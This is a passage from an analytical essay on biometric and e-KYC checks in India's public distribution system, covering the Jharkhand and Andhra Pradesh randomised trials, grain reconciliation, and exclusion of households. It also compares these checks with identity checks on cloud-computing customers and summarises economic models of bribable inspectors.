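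Two districts, YSR Kadapa and Vizianagaram, had failure rates above 5%, twice the state average. At a more local level, the number of failures didn't closely follow the number of cards, which suggests that worn-out scanners or badly trained dealers may have been part of the problem. The error messages didn't distinguish a worn finger from a dirty scanner, so they couldn't confirm this.

Only 5,264 cards failed in both November and December, so most of these households didn't fail every time. But households have to pass the check every month, and if failures were random, a 2.5% monthly rate would affect 26% of them at least once a year (1 − 0.975¹²). The true share would be somewhat lower, because some households fail repeatedly.

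People can still get their rations after a failed scan, since the dealer can try another finger or another method. IDR, an Indian website on social development, cites a 2020 survey in which more than 30% of people who had experienced an authentication failure at a ration shop got no rations. If that rate applied to Andhra Pradesh in December 2017, about 28,000 households went without. This is a rough guess because it combines figures from two different studies.

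Newer devices may do better than those of 2017, but in July 2026 a parliamentary committee still listed biometric failures among elderly people and manual labourers as a recurring difficulty, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). The government told Parliament in March 2026 that dealers distribute 98.75% of grain through digital authentication (ETV Bharat, *Govt Tells Parliament 41.41 Lakh Fake Ration Cards Deleted In 2025*, 2026). But this figure counts only grain that dealers recorded as handed over, so it doesn't fall when someone fails the scan and goes home with nothing.

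The checks may also burden people who do get their grain. *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (Mudliar, 2026) describes fieldwork in rural Rajasthan, where a person whose fingerprint scan fails three times may have to wait hours, or until the next day, to try again. Labourers lose wages while they wait. Many families send a child instead, because children's fingers are less worn, and the child misses school. Authentication records that Mudliar obtained through a freedom-of-information request show that poor families relied on children more than better-off families did.

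### Checking 800 million people again

India has since gone further and asked everyone on a ration card to verify their identity again. Under this electronic know-your-customer (e-KYC) drive, each person has to match a fingerprint, iris or face to their own Aadhaar record. The drive has a sensible purpose, because one member can collect for the whole household, and the other names on the card may belong to people who have died, moved away or never existed.

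In March 2025 the food ministry told the states to finish verifying beneficiaries by the end of April, and warned that it would otherwise withhold subsidies and reduce grain allocations. IDR reports that the states had verified about 76% of people at that point, ranging from 98% in Karnataka to under 7% in Delhi. By 30 July 2026 the share was 90.64%, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October*. If that is a share of the programme's 806 million beneficiaries, about 75 million people were still unverified fifteen months after the deadline.

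That total does not show how many are dead or invented and how many are migrants, small children or people with worn fingers. In Assam alone, 3.8 million people had yet to complete the check by January 2026, and district officials warned that these people might lose their entitlement (The Sentinel's *Assam makes e-KYC mandatory for all NFSA ration cards, warns of deletion*). Kerala asked for a later deadline in October (Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC*, 2026), and Karnataka moved its own from 10 to 30 November.

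The drive led Odisha to remove 328,932 dead people and 61,882 ineligible people from its ration list (ThePrint's *Odisha removes 3.9 lakh ineligible beneficiaries from PDS database*). This is a real gain, because an insider can collect grain on a dead person's card for years. But Odisha also suspended rice for more than two million people who hadn't completed the check, about five times as many as it removed.

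States deleted 22.5 million cards between 2021 and 2025, including 4.1 million in 2025. It's unclear how many were deleted because of e-KYC, and the food ministry told the Parliament of India in a written answer that it had no data on this. In another answer, the ministry said that e-KYC doesn't marginalise anyone and that it had advised states to verify each suspect case, including in the field, before deleting a card. Without that data, it is hard to see how the ministry could be confident that e-KYC doesn't marginalise anyone.

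The pattern of deletions also suggests that their number depends on more than the amount of fraud. Haryana deleted no ration cards in 2021 and 1.34 million in 2025, nearly a third of the national total for that year (Hindustan Times' *Haryana deletes 27 lakh ration cards in four years*). Ghost beneficiaries are unlikely to have multiplied that quickly in one state, so officials there probably began to look harder or changed how they judged cases.

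The next round depends on an even weaker sign of fraud. In July 2026 the parliamentary committee counted 29.1 million suspect beneficiaries. About 3.4 million were listed as dead and 3 million as duplicates, but 22 million were suspected because their cards were inactive. In September an unnamed official told Hindustan Times that the government would disable the entitlements of 15.8 million people who hadn't used their cards for six months. They would have three months to restore their entitlements by completing e-KYC.

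Rajendran Narayanan, of Azim Premji University, objects that this makes citizens responsible for the state's record-keeping. He wants village committees to find out why someone stopped collecting. The person may have died or migrated, but may also have given up because of a faulty scanner or a dishonest dealer, in which case disabling the card punishes the victim.

An unused card costs the government money only if the government sends grain for it. Reconciliation could stop those deliveries without changing anyone's entitlement, but the card would stay active and open to the kind of tampering that investigators allege in Uttar Pradesh. A reasonable compromise would be to freeze the card and let its owner reactivate it on the spot at the next visit, instead of setting a deadline that a migrant may never hear about.

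### When the dealer runs the check

Campaigners also object that the e-KYC drive relies on ration dealers to perform the checks, so a dealer can now decide whether somebody stays on the roll. This objection matters more for a problem involving insiders. The researchers writing for IDR say dealers have reportedly demanded large sums from migrants to update their records. Since June 2024 migrants have had the right to start the process at any ration shop, but a painter in Mumbai told the researchers that a dealer there had sent him back to his village in Jharkhand.

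Many dealers didn't want to verify people. A dealers' association in Delhi went to court in December 2024, calling the work forced labour and arguing that its members' licences covered only handing out grain. Their objection was reasonable. A stricter check that an insider controls may reduce identity fraud but also give him approvals to sell.

Honest mistakes by dealers can be almost as damaging. Down To Earth's *Many go without ration, pension in villages as Aadhaar E-KYC & biometrics* describes two women in Rajasthan, both called Bhuri Bai. A dealer attached one woman's fingerprint to the other's Aadhaar number, so a woman entitled to 5 kg could collect the 25 kg meant for a family of five. The dealer told them to share. When the family kept complaining, he restored its grain informally and added the woman entitled to 5 kg to another household's allocation, but that household refused to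 share. She applied to the district supply officer, but nothing changed.

Similar mistakes affected pensions nearby. One block recorded about 280 wrong links in a year and corrected around 180. Local staff had made the errors, but only the state government in Jaipur could approve corrections, and it stopped doing so in April 2024. After that, everyone involved in a mix-up had to close their accounts and start again. One widow had gone more than a year without her pension because two neighbours, who were still being paid, were afraid to close their accounts.

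### Privacy and access in the cloud

*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) sets out the objections to the American proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. It predicts trouble over privacy, trade secrets and the reach of American law. These are predictions about a proposed rule, not counts of customers whom a provider had refused or delayed.

Foreign users had the most to lose. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans could entrench American dominance by slowing other countries' AI development. European governments already disliked depending on a few American cloud companies, and Washington would now be able to order one of them to cut off a customer. Allison and Triolo note that other governments might not understand how Washington made such decisions. A customer that doesn't know why it lost service can't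 easily appeal.

The proposal would have required providers to report how a foreign developer protects its systems and whether it has suffered a breach. These reports would help the government spot weights at risk of theft, but they would also create a list of valuable models and their weak points that a foreign intelligence service, or an insider at the provider, would want.

Ordinary identity records carry a similar risk. Stolen fingerprints can't be replaced the way a stolen card number can. Ngullie (2025) points out in *Biometric Governance and Human Rights* that India still enrolled over a billion people in Aadhaar, its biometric ID system, before it passed a data protection law in 2023. She interviewed 50 people from vulnerable groups in Nagaland and argues for more flexible forms of identification, chosen with local communities.

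A cloud provider can keep less data by having a separate company check customers' passports and send back only a confirmation. A thief who broke into the provider would then find no passports. However, investigators would also have to go to the checking company to trace a customer, and its staff would become insiders too.

American officials could defend the reports on AI training by pointing out that they would affect only the handful of foreign companies rich enough to train the most advanced models. That defense doesn't cover the identity checks, which would have applied to every foreign customer. The cost of a check doesn't shrink with the size of the order. If proving who owns a company takes $2,000 of staff time and legal advice, that adds 0.02% to a $10 million contract and 40% to a $5,000 one.

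A programme that gives vetted organisations access to a restricted model has no obvious way to admit a security researcher who works alone, even one with a long record of finding serious flaws. A criminal group that controls a registered company may look like a more conventional applicant. Developers could accept other evidence, such as published work or references from people they trust, but the employee who weighs that evidence would then have more discretion, which they could abuse.

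### Exceptions and who grants them

The usual remedy is to offer people another way to get access. India's government has advised states not to deny people food because of a failed scan or a broken network, and it provides iris scans, one-time passwords and offline devices. Karnataka lets people complete e-KYC at home with face recognition on a phone. Singh and Chhatre suggest a cheaper measure, testing in advance which of a person's fingers scans best.

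Fallbacks tend to work worst for the people who need them most. Mudliar found that people who rely on one-time passwords have to pay regularly to keep a phone number active and visit an enrolment centre whenever the number changes. Some families share one phone, and the main earner has it at work when the code arrives.

A fallback that requires nothing from the recipient, such as letting the dealer approve people he knows, would avoid this, but it would also let him approve people who never came. Suppose each shop serves 200 cards, and the state lets the dealer override the scanner a fixed number of times a month. At Andhra Pradesh's average failure rate, five households will need an override, but at the rate in YSR Kadapa about ten will. If the limit is five, half of the households that fail in Kadapa get no grain that month. If it is ten, a dealer with the average failure rate has five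 overrides left over, which he could use to claim 125 kg of grain a month at 25 kg per household.

Checking exceptions afterwards works better than rationing them. The device can record each override, and somebody who doesn't answer to the dealer can visit a random tenth of the households involved. A dealer who invents five overrides a month makes 60 in a year, and the chance that the visits miss all of them is about 0.2% (0.9⁶⁰). Nobody goes without food while waiting for an investigation. The estimate assumes that the visitor is honest and that the household has no reason to cover for the dealer.

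Exemptions for small cloud users need a similar safeguard. Suppose a provider skips the full identity check for accounts that use under 1,000 chip-hours a month, and one reseller has 500 such accounts. Together they could use 500,000 chip-hours a month and reach the 2.8 million in the earlier training example in less than six months. If the provider also limits the reseller's unverified accounts to a combined 50,000 chip-hours a month, reaching that total would take more than four and a half years. Students could still sign up easily, but a reseller with many small customers would have to verify some of them.

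Appeals need to go to someone other than the person who refused. A customer turned away by a reseller should be able to apply directly to the cloud provider, and a cardholder should be able to get a wrong link corrected without the dealer's help. The reviewer needs the power to fix the mistake and a deadline for fixing it. In the case of the widow in Rajasthan, a sympathetic local official wrote 15 or 16 letters on such cases but couldn't change the record.

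Whether users should keep their access during an appeal depends on whether the provider can undo a mistake. A ration programme can keep supplying a household whose eligibility is in doubt for three months, using 15 kg of grain per person, and a cloud company can let a small account run while it checks the documents. But a provider can't undo the theft of model weights, while an engineer whose request is wrongly refused may lose a few days of work, so even a small chance that she is helping a thief can justify making her wait.

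## Does biometric verification reduce diversion? The Indian experiments

Supporters of identity checks expect diversion to fall once the provider knows who each recipient is, while supporters of account checks expect dishonest dealers to keep diverting goods, with better records. Researchers can seldom test this because governments usually introduce identity checks without leaving a comparable group unaffected. In 2016, however, the government of Jharkhand used a lottery to decide which areas would get fingerprint devices first.

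### How the Jharkhand trial worked

Muralidharan and colleagues excluded seven of the state's 24 districts, one because the devices had already arrived and six because the government was changing its kerosene subsidy there. They then drew 10 of the remaining 17 at random. Those ten contained 132 sub-districts, with an average of 73 ration shops and 96,000 people each. The researchers randomly assigned 87 sub-districts to the treatment group, whose shops began to get devices in August 2016, and the other 45 to the control group, whose shops got them in April and May 2017. The control group was smaller because the government wanted to delay the devices in as few areas as possible.

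The lottery covered whole sub-districts instead of single shops so that the results would include knock-on effects. For example, if the devices kept stolen rice off the market, the local price of rice might rise for everyone.

Official records showed deliveries to all of the nearly 9,000 shops in the study area. To find out what households received, the researchers chose three shops in each sub-district and ten households from each shop's list. They interviewed 3,840 households once before the devices arrived and three times in 2017, which gave them reports for every month from January to November.

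They valued each item at the difference between its market price and its ration price. Rice cost about 23 rupees a kilo in the market and 3 rupees at the ration shop, so each kilo was worth 20 rupees to a household. If the government sent 24 kg for a family and the family reported receiving 20 kg, the missing 4 kg counted as 80 rupees of leakage.

By early 2017, 91% of households in treated areas said their dealer was using a device, compared with 6% in control areas, so the difference in outcomes between the two groups is close to the effect of the devices.

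The lottery didn't cover reconciliation. Jharkhand began deducting recorded stock from deliveries everywhere in July 2017, which left no shops for comparison. The researchers therefore used an event study, comparing each group's results after July with its own trend over the previous six months. This assumes that the trend would have continued without reconciliation.

Two features of the reform make that assumption easier to accept. First, the state reconciled rice and wheat but not sugar, salt or kerosene, which came through the same shops. A flood or a truckers' strike in July would probably have disrupted all five. Second, the lottery had given treated shops about nine more months of digital records than control shops, so the state could deduct more grain from them. If deliveries fell more in treated areas, reconciliation was the likely cause.

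### Where the food was going

Before the control areas got their devices, the government sent them goods worth 579 rupees per ration card per month. Households received 463 rupees' worth, so 116 rupees' worth, or 20%, did not reach them.

Most of the loss came from the roughly 15% of households that received no goods in a given month. They account for about 87 rupees (15% of 579) of the missing 116. The other households received about 94% of what they were due.

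Few of these households were ghosts, since ghosts made up at most 3% of the sample. Only 1% of the households that never collected their cheap food said they hadn't tried because they didn't need it. The rest had tried and failed, or thought trying was pointless.

A fingerprint check could still have helped in principle, because a dealer can't easily record a sale to a customer who never touched the scanner. But before reconciliation, a dealer who gave a family nothing could record no sale and keep the grain.

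### What fingerprints did on their own

The devices didn't reduce leakage. Between January and March 2017, the government sent treated areas about 12 rupees more in value per card each month than control areas, apparently because it supplied more rice and less wheat. The value households received barely changed. Estimated leakage rose by 14 rupees, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.7% of the value sent to a rise of 6.6%. At best, the devices cut leakage from 20% to a little over 18%.

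They also made rations harder to collect. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, from an average of 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month. The cost of collecting rations, including lost time and travel, rose by 7 rupees a month, or 17%. The state paid another 6 rupees per card per month for the devices.

The loss fell mainly on the 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card before the trial. They lost an average of 49 rupees' worth of goods a month, or 12.6% of the 390 rupees' worth that unlinked households in control areas received. Muralidharan and colleagues also give the loss as 10.6%, which matches 49 rupees as a share of what the average control household received. The 12.6% figure better describes what these families lost because it compares them with other unlinked households.

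The chance of getting nothing in a month rose by 10 percentage points for unlinked households. They made up almost a quarter of the sample, so this explains nearly all of the 2.4-point rise among all households. The overall rise is less certain than the result for unlinked households because it is significant only at the 10% level. If the overall estimate is right, the devices cut off almost 300,000 people across the 17 districts that the sample represents.

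Poor network coverage was apparently not to blame, since results were no worse where the mobile signal was weak or where the device had to check each print online. The problem for unlinked households was that the device listed only people with a linked Aadhaar number, and the dealer had no effective way to override it.

Dealers seem to have expected the records to matter later. Those in treated areas reported 18% lower profits than control dealers, and their estimate of the bribe needed for a new shop licence was 72% lower. Deliveries to their shops hadn't fallen, so Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that the dealers were preparing for reconciliation, perhaps by storing grain they would once have sold. The bribe result is suggestive at best, because only about a third of dealers answered that question.

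### When the state began to use the records

In July 2017, the value of rice and wheat that the state sent to control areas fell by 92 rupees per card, or 19%. In treated areas, it fell by 182 rupees, or 37%. The average shop there had 7,715 kg of undistributed grain on its books, compared with 3,346 kg in control areas. Deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene did not fall comparably.

Dealers absorbed most of the cut, and households bore the rest. Households received 20 rupees less in control areas (22% of the fall in deliveries) and 62 rupees less in treated areas (34%). The share of beneficiaries who got nothing rose by 4.3 percentage points in control areas and 13 points in treated areas. Across the 17 districts, that meant 1.2 to 1.7 million more people went without rations in July, depending on when the districts outside the trial had received their devices.

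The effects soon faded. The path below combines the event study's estimates of an initial change in July and a steady monthly change after that. Each number is the difference from the earlier trend, in rupees per card.

| 2017 | Sent, treated | Received, treated | Sent, control | Received, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | −182 | −62 | −92 | −20 |
| August | −118 | −49 | −61 | −17 |
| September | −54 | −36 | −30 | −14 |
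| October | +10 | −23 | +1 | −11 |

By October the state was sending about as much grain as it would have sent without reconciliation, but households were still getting less. Leakage in treated areas was an estimated 120 rupees below trend in July and 33 rupees above it in October. The October figures are rough because they are based on a straight-line model of the change, but they provide no evidence that the reform was still saving grain after four months.

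Over the whole period, deliveries to treated areas were 17% lower than they would otherwise have been, and households bore 49% of the reduction. In control areas, deliveries were 9% lower, and households bore 34% of the reduction.

Households had signed for more grain than they received, so an official relying on the devices' records would have underestimated the harm to them.

Dealers and cardholders complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months, then resumed it in August 2018. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) report in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs* that the state then settled stocks every month or two instead of charging dealers for many months at once. Their surveys had ended by then, so they couldn't measure whether the new version worked better.

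### Would forgiving the past have helped?

Muralidharan and colleagues think households suffered mainly because the state tried to recover grain that dealers had already sold or let spoil, so they estimated what would have happened if every shop had started July with a recorded stock of zero.

The lottery made this possible because it gave treated shops larger recorded stocks for reasons unrelated to the dealers' honesty. A simplified version of the calculation uses only the two groups' averages. Treated shops had 4,369 kg more on their books than control shops, and their customers lost 42 rupees more per household, or about 0.96 rupees for every 100 kg. At that rate, the 3,346 kg on control shops' books would account for a loss of about 32 rupees. Control shops' customers lost only 20 rupees, so by this estimate customers of a shop with no recorded stock would have gained about 12 rupees.

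The full model, which uses data from individual shops and allows for differences between areas, gives a gain to households of 7 rupees and a cut in deliveries of 59 rupees, so leakage would have fallen by 66 rupees. That is 13.4% of the value of the rice and wheat the government was sending in January 2017, and 77% of the value of what was then going missing.

The 95% confidence interval for the gain to households runs from a loss of about 18 rupees to a gain of about 33, so the data can't rule out a loss of about 4% of what households had been receiving. The saving seems sensitive to the choice of model, since the simplified calculation gives a fall in deliveries of only 23 rupees, rather than 59.

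The estimate assumes that getting a device early affected July's results only through the recorded stock. A lottery makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds. Treated dealers had about nine more months to practise getting signatures for grain they kept, and unlinked families in their areas had longer under the new rules to link a card. If either affected how people fared in July, the model would wrongly attribute some of that effect to recorded stock.

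The model also assumes that the relationship remains linear down to zero stock. This is a modest extrapolation, since 15% of the shops had less than a tenth of a month's entitlement on their books.

A harder problem is that, in the same model, the estimated saving from reduced deliveries shrinks by 18 rupees a month, from 59 rupees in July to 5 in October. Forgiving old debts might have made the rule easier to enforce by reducing complaints, but we can't tell from the trial whether Jharkhand would have kept enforcing it.

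### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

An earlier trial by the same researchers had much better results. Between 2010 and 2012, Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric Smartcards for two cash programmes, a set of pensions and a scheme that guarantees paid work to rural households. In eight districts with about 20 million rural people, a lottery again decided which sub-districts got the cards first. The last areas to join, two years later, served as the control group. The researchers carried out nearly 16,000 household surveys and compared the answers with official payments.

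In the work programme, leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points from 30.8%, a reduction of 41%. In the pension programme, it fell by 2.9 points from 6%, a reduction of nearly half. Government spending did not fall, so the recovered money went to the people it was meant for. Workers' reported weekly earnings from the work programme rose by 24%. They also got paid sooner and spent 19% less time collecting the money. The fall in leakage in the work programme was worth nine times the cost of the new system.

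The reform changed who paid workers as well as how their identities were checked. Previously, the official who reported how much work people had done also handled their pay. Under the new system, a bank paid workers through an agent in the village, so an official who exaggerated someone's hours no longer received the extra money. The trial therefore tested a modest split of authority together with the biometrics.

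Muralidharan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the biometrics from that of the local agents. In villages that switched to a local agent, payments became quicker and more convenient for everyone, including people without a Smartcard. Leakage fell only among people who had enrolled for one. The researchers conclude that the agents improved the service and the biometrics reduced the theft. But people within a village weren't chosen by lottery to enroll, so this evidence is weaker than the overall result.

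Andhra Pradesh also introduced the cards more slowly, over three to five years, and never made them compulsory. It had tried them in other districts first. If a scan failed, staff could take a fingerprint on paper or ask a trusted local official to confirm the person's identity. Two years after the launch in the study areas, fewer than half of payments used biometrics.

These exceptions meant that an official could route false payments through the manual system. Some may have done so, but leakage still fell by two-fifths. The researchers found no evidence that the cards had cut off legitimate recipients.

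Several things could explain the difference from Jharkhand. Most of the money that Smartcards saved had been going to invented people or to households that hadn't done any work. Biometrics are well suited to stopping that kind of fraud, and Jharkhand had little of it. Recipients in Andhra Pradesh also collected cash, which they could count, from an agent who hadn't written the claim.

Muralidharan and colleagues emphasise political priorities instead. Andhra Pradesh designed its reform to improve the service, and Jharkhand designed its reform to save money. They doubt that weak administration explains Jharkhand's results, because the state had devices working in over 90% of shops within six months. Their explanation is plausible, especially as an account of who lost access. But the two states also differed in the type of fraud, the goods they delivered and the role of the agent, and two trials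 are too few to say how much each factor mattered.

The Andhra Pradesh government almost scrapped the Smartcards anyway. Officials who could no longer take a share of the payments reported every malfunction and inconvenience, and political leaders had no easy way to tell whether recipients were worse off. When the researchers asked recipients, 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners preferred the new system.

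### Karnataka's ration shops and subsidised gas

Evidence from Karnataka suggests that fingerprint devices can reduce grain diversion slightly. *Leveraging digital technology to improve monitoring and planning* (Ganesh, Deo and Devalkar, 2024) evaluated the devices using data from more than 3,300 of the state's ration shops between 2013 and 2015. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in diversion at shops that got a device with the change at shops that hadn't. This method removes fixed differences between shops, but it can still mislead if officials installed devices first in shops that were about to improve for other reasons.

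*Grain to Gain* (2025), a summary from the Indian School of Business, where Deo and Devalkar teach, reports that the devices reduced diversion by up to 4%, but doesn't specify what the 4% is a share of. The study started from the premise that nearly half of the grain in India's food programme never reached beneficiaries. Cutting that loss by 4% would save about 2% of the grain sent, while cutting it by 4 percentage points would save about 4%. In either case, more than nine-tenths of the diversion continued.

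The smaller figure is close to 1.7% of the value sent, the best result consistent with the Jharkhand trial. The larger figure would mean the states really differed, though Karnataka may have had more ghost cards for the devices to detect. ISB also warns that policymakers must address workarounds, and sees a further benefit in the sales and stock data the devices collect.

Identity checks appear to have reduced diversion more for cooking gas, where fraud relied on fake accounts. The economist Prabhat Barnwal studied a reform that paid the subsidy into bank accounts linked to Aadhaar. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, household purchases of subsidised gas fell by 11 to 14% when districts joined and recovered when the government unexpectedly cancelled the scheme. The black-market price of fuel fell when the scheme ended, consistent with diverted cylinders becoming available again. Barnwal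 had no household records of what people received, so some of the fall in purchases may have come from real families who lost access.

### The "pain without gain" dispute

Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi interpret the Jharkhand results very differently from the original researchers. With a colleague, they had surveyed 890 households in 32 villages in June 2017 and concluded that fingerprint checks brought "pain without gain", because people made more trips and some lost their food, while dealers diverted as much as before.

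The two sides disagree about reconciliation, but neither disputes this as a description of fingerprints alone. The randomised trial is the better evidence for it, because the earlier survey had no records of what the government sent to each shop and so couldn't measure leakage directly.

In a rejoinder on the economics site Ideas for India, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi complained that articles and a tweet about the study gave the impression that an experiment had shown a fall in leakage. Muralidharan and his co-authors replied that they hadn't meant to mislead and were equally confident in both sets of results, but accepted that they should have distinguished between them. The complaint was fair, because the part of the reform that the lottery tested had no measurable effect on leakage, and a newspaper reader could easily have concluded the opposite.

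The two sides also disagreed about whether reconciliation caused the drop in July. Muralidharan and his co-authors made the stronger case. They pointed out that the drop was sudden, that sugar, salt and kerosene showed no similar drop, and that the fall was larger in areas that the lottery had given more recorded stock. They added that nobody had offered another explanation. They also cited dealers' lower estimates of licence bribes, but this is weaker evidence because it shows what some dealers expected, not what they stole.

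The drop in measured leakage may not have meant less theft. The Ideas for India rejoinder calls the drop a temporary recovery of past losses. Suppose a dealer receives 1,000 kg in June, hands out 800 kg and puts 200 kg in his storeroom. The researchers' measure counts the 200 kg as leakage, although he hasn't sold it yet. In July the state sends only 600 kg, and he hands out 800 kg by emptying the storeroom. Measured leakage for July is minus 200 kg, an improvement of 400 kg on June, even though he stole nothing in either month.

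Reconciliation may still have prevented a theft in this example, because the dealer might otherwise have sold the stored grain. But the state can recover old stock only once. If reconciliation had also stopped new theft, deliveries would have stayed below the full quota after the old stock ran out. Instead, deliveries in Jharkhand had returned to their earlier trend by October.

Muralidharan and his co-authors attribute the recovery to laxer enforcement after July. They therefore consider July a better guide to a properly enforced policy than the four-month average their critics quoted. Households bore 34% of the cut in treated areas in July, and 49% on average over the four months. But July is also an imperfect guide, because the state tried to recover the most old stock that month. The four-month figure is more useful for judging what the policy did to people in 2017.

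In a closing comment in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) said that their main concern had always been the lack of evidence for a sustained reduction in leakage, rather than the lack of an experiment. They are right that this evidence is missing. The Jharkhand study shows that a government can use signed records to put pressure on dealers for a month or two, and that dealers will pass part of the loss on to their customers. It doesn't show that the state reduced theft permanently.

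The two sides also disagreed about the estimate for a fresh start. The rejoinder called it very speculative and questioned, without saying why, whether the lottery was a valid way to isolate the effect of old stock. Muralidharan and his co-authors found this puzzling, since random assignment is the textbook way to do it. Random assignment answers one common objection, that dishonest dealers might have accumulated more recorded stock. But it doesn't rule out other effects of having had the device for longer, so the estimate is a good reason to try monthly reconciliation from zero but doesn't prove that it would work.

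Drèze and colleagues also noted that the researchers hadn't mentioned reconciliation in their first published plan for the study, and suspected that each disappointing result led to a new promise about what biometrics would do. But the researchers filed a second plan in April 2018, after the events but before they received the delivery records or analysed the later surveys. That limited their freedom to pick a method that would give flattering results. The timing also matters less because the state had introduced the devices partly to make reconciliation possible.

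The critics also doubted that Jharkhand needed fingerprints because leakage had already fallen without them. The Ideas for India rejoinder puts leakage in the state at 80 to 85% in surveys between 2001-02 and 2007-08. Drèze and Khera's estimate for 2011-12 was 44%, and the control areas were losing 20% in early 2017, before most of their shops had a working scanner. The rejoinder credits wider coverage, computerised records, public audits and campaigns to tell people what they were due. These estimates come from different surveys and nobody has isolated the effect of each reform, but the fall is far larger than any reduction biometrics achieved in the trial.

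Both sides agree that reconciliation doesn't require a live connection to the Aadhaar database. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi would use smartcards, which they consider simpler and more reliable. Muralidharan and his co-authors think the technology mattered less than the lack of a way to override it, because online and offline shops in Jharkhand had similar results.

The rejoinder illustrates the danger with a widow whose fingerprints are too rough to scan. Before reconciliation, her dealer could still give her rice without losing anything himself. Afterwards, if he gave her rice without a scan, the state would cut his next delivery by that amount. A smartcard that worked without a fingerprint would help her, as would a manual override that credited the dealer for the sale.

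## What weakens collusion between distributors, recipients and inspectors

Even with fingerprint checks and reconciliation, Jharkhand's government had no independent measure of how much grain people took home, and customers signed for more than they received. An inspector could weigh the grain at the counter, but the dealer may be able to bribe the inspector. A dealer who keeps 360 kg a month and makes 20 rupees per kg has 7,200 rupees a month to share.

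A second inspector gives the distributor one more person to bribe, which may or may not stop him. Economists have developed theories of bribable overseers since the 1980s, and a few field trials have measured what happens when a government changes who hires the inspector or what recipients know.

### A supervisor with something to sell

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) sets out the model that much of the later theory builds on. A principal, such as the owner of a company, hires an agent to do work and a supervisor to watch the agent. The agent's output depends partly on effort and partly on conditions that the principal can't see. When conditions are good, the agent can work less, produce an ordinary amount and claim that conditions were bad. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of the true conditions and sometimes learns nothing. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it and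 say he found none.

If a ration shop inspector finds proof that would cost a dealer 5,000 rupees in fines, the dealer will pay up to 5,000 rupees to keep it hidden. An inspector on a fixed salary loses nothing by accepting even a small bribe if the government never finds out. If the government offers him 3,000 rupees for each violation he proves, he and the dealer can still agree on a bribe of 4,000 rupees, which leaves each of them 1,000 rupees better off than an honest report would. The government has to offer at least 5,000 rupees to outbid the dealer.

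Harsher penalties don't solve this problem, because they also increase the bribe a dealer will pay. If the government doubles the fine to 10,000 rupees, the dealer will pay twice as much to avoid it, and the government has to double the inspector's reward too. The government could instead reduce what the dealer gains from cheating, for example by narrowing the gap between the ration price and the market price, but a food subsidy is meant to create that gap.

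Tirole concludes that collusion can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top. An inspector who expects to sell his findings may still look hard for violations, but the government won't hear about them.

Large rewards for reporting violations can encourage false reports, a problem the model excludes by assuming that nobody can forge proof. If inspectors can invent a violation, a reward of 5,000 rupees gives them a reason to accuse honest dealers, or to demand money for not accusing them. The government therefore needs a way to catch false reports and penalize the inspectors who make them.

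### Secret differences in pay

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes paying inspectors different amounts and keeping each inspector's pay secret from the people they inspect. In the model, an inspector sees whether somebody has broken the law and can destroy the evidence for a bribe. The government sometimes discovers a false report later, through a repeat inspection, a tip or an accident, and then dismisses the inspector.

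Suppose a cloud reseller can make $40,000 by serving a forbidden customer, and prosecution would cost it $100,000. An inspector who hides the violation has a 50% chance of losing his job. If he loses it, he loses his premium, which is how much more this job pays than the next best one he could get.

If every inspector has a premium of $32,000, taking a bribe costs him $16,000 on average. The reseller offers slightly more than that, the inspector accepts, and the reseller keeps almost $24,000. To make the crime unprofitable while paying all inspectors the same premium, the government has to raise each premium to $80,000. The smallest acceptable bribe is then about $40,000, which uses up the reseller's whole profit.

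Now suppose the government gives 40% of inspectors a premium of $80,000 and the other 60% no premium. The average is still $32,000, but the reseller doesn't know whether its inspector receives the premium.

| Bribe offered | Inspectors who accept | Reseller's average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | −$60,000 |
| Just over $0 | 60% | About $0 |
| $20,000 | 60% | −$12,000 |
| Just over $40,000 | All | About $0 |

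A tiny bribe succeeds with the 60% who have nothing to lose, but the other 40% refuse it and report the crime, which costs the reseller an average of $40,000 (40% of $100,000). A bribe large enough for everyone to accept also costs $40,000. The reseller can't make a profit either way, and the government spends 60% less on premiums than equal pay would require. If the government spreads the premiums between zero and $80,000 in the best proportions, the average premium falls to about $18,700.

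The saving depends on keeping each inspector's premium secret. A reseller that knew the premiums would bribe the inspectors with low ones and follow the rules around the others. It doesn't learn much by asking, since inspectors with a low premium gain by pretending to have a high one and holding out for a larger bribe. A payslip would reveal the premium, but Ortner and Chassang assume that inspectors can't prove what they earn, which is more plausible for discretionary bonuses and promotion prospects than for a published salary scale. The government also has to resist giving everyone the low premium once resellers believe that some inspectors get the high one, which is easier if it fixes the total budget first.

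### When secret pay backfires

The example assumes that inspectors care only about money. In reality, some are more reluctant than others to take a bribe, and the briber already has to guess how reluctant each one is. Ortner and Chassang show that adding a second source of uncertainty in this situation can make corruption easier.

Suppose 4% of inspectors will take a bribe that exceeds their expected loss of pay by $20,000, 16% will if the difference is $40,000, and 36% will if it is $60,000. If all of them expect to lose $20,000, a bribe of $60,000 leaves them $40,000 ahead, so 16% accept. If half expect to lose nothing and half expect to lose $40,000, 36% of the first group and 4% of the second accept the same bribe. The average is 20%, so unequal pay leads to more corruption at the same cost to the government.

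This happened because each extra dollar in the example wins over more inspectors than the last. If each extra dollar wins over fewer, unequal pay helps. The government seldom knows which case it faces, because inspectors don't reveal whether they are honest. Ortner and Chassang prove that if the best bribe under equal pay would be less than half the cost of prosecution, some inequality in pay is better than none. Using this rule requires knowing the size of bribes, which is also hard to observe.

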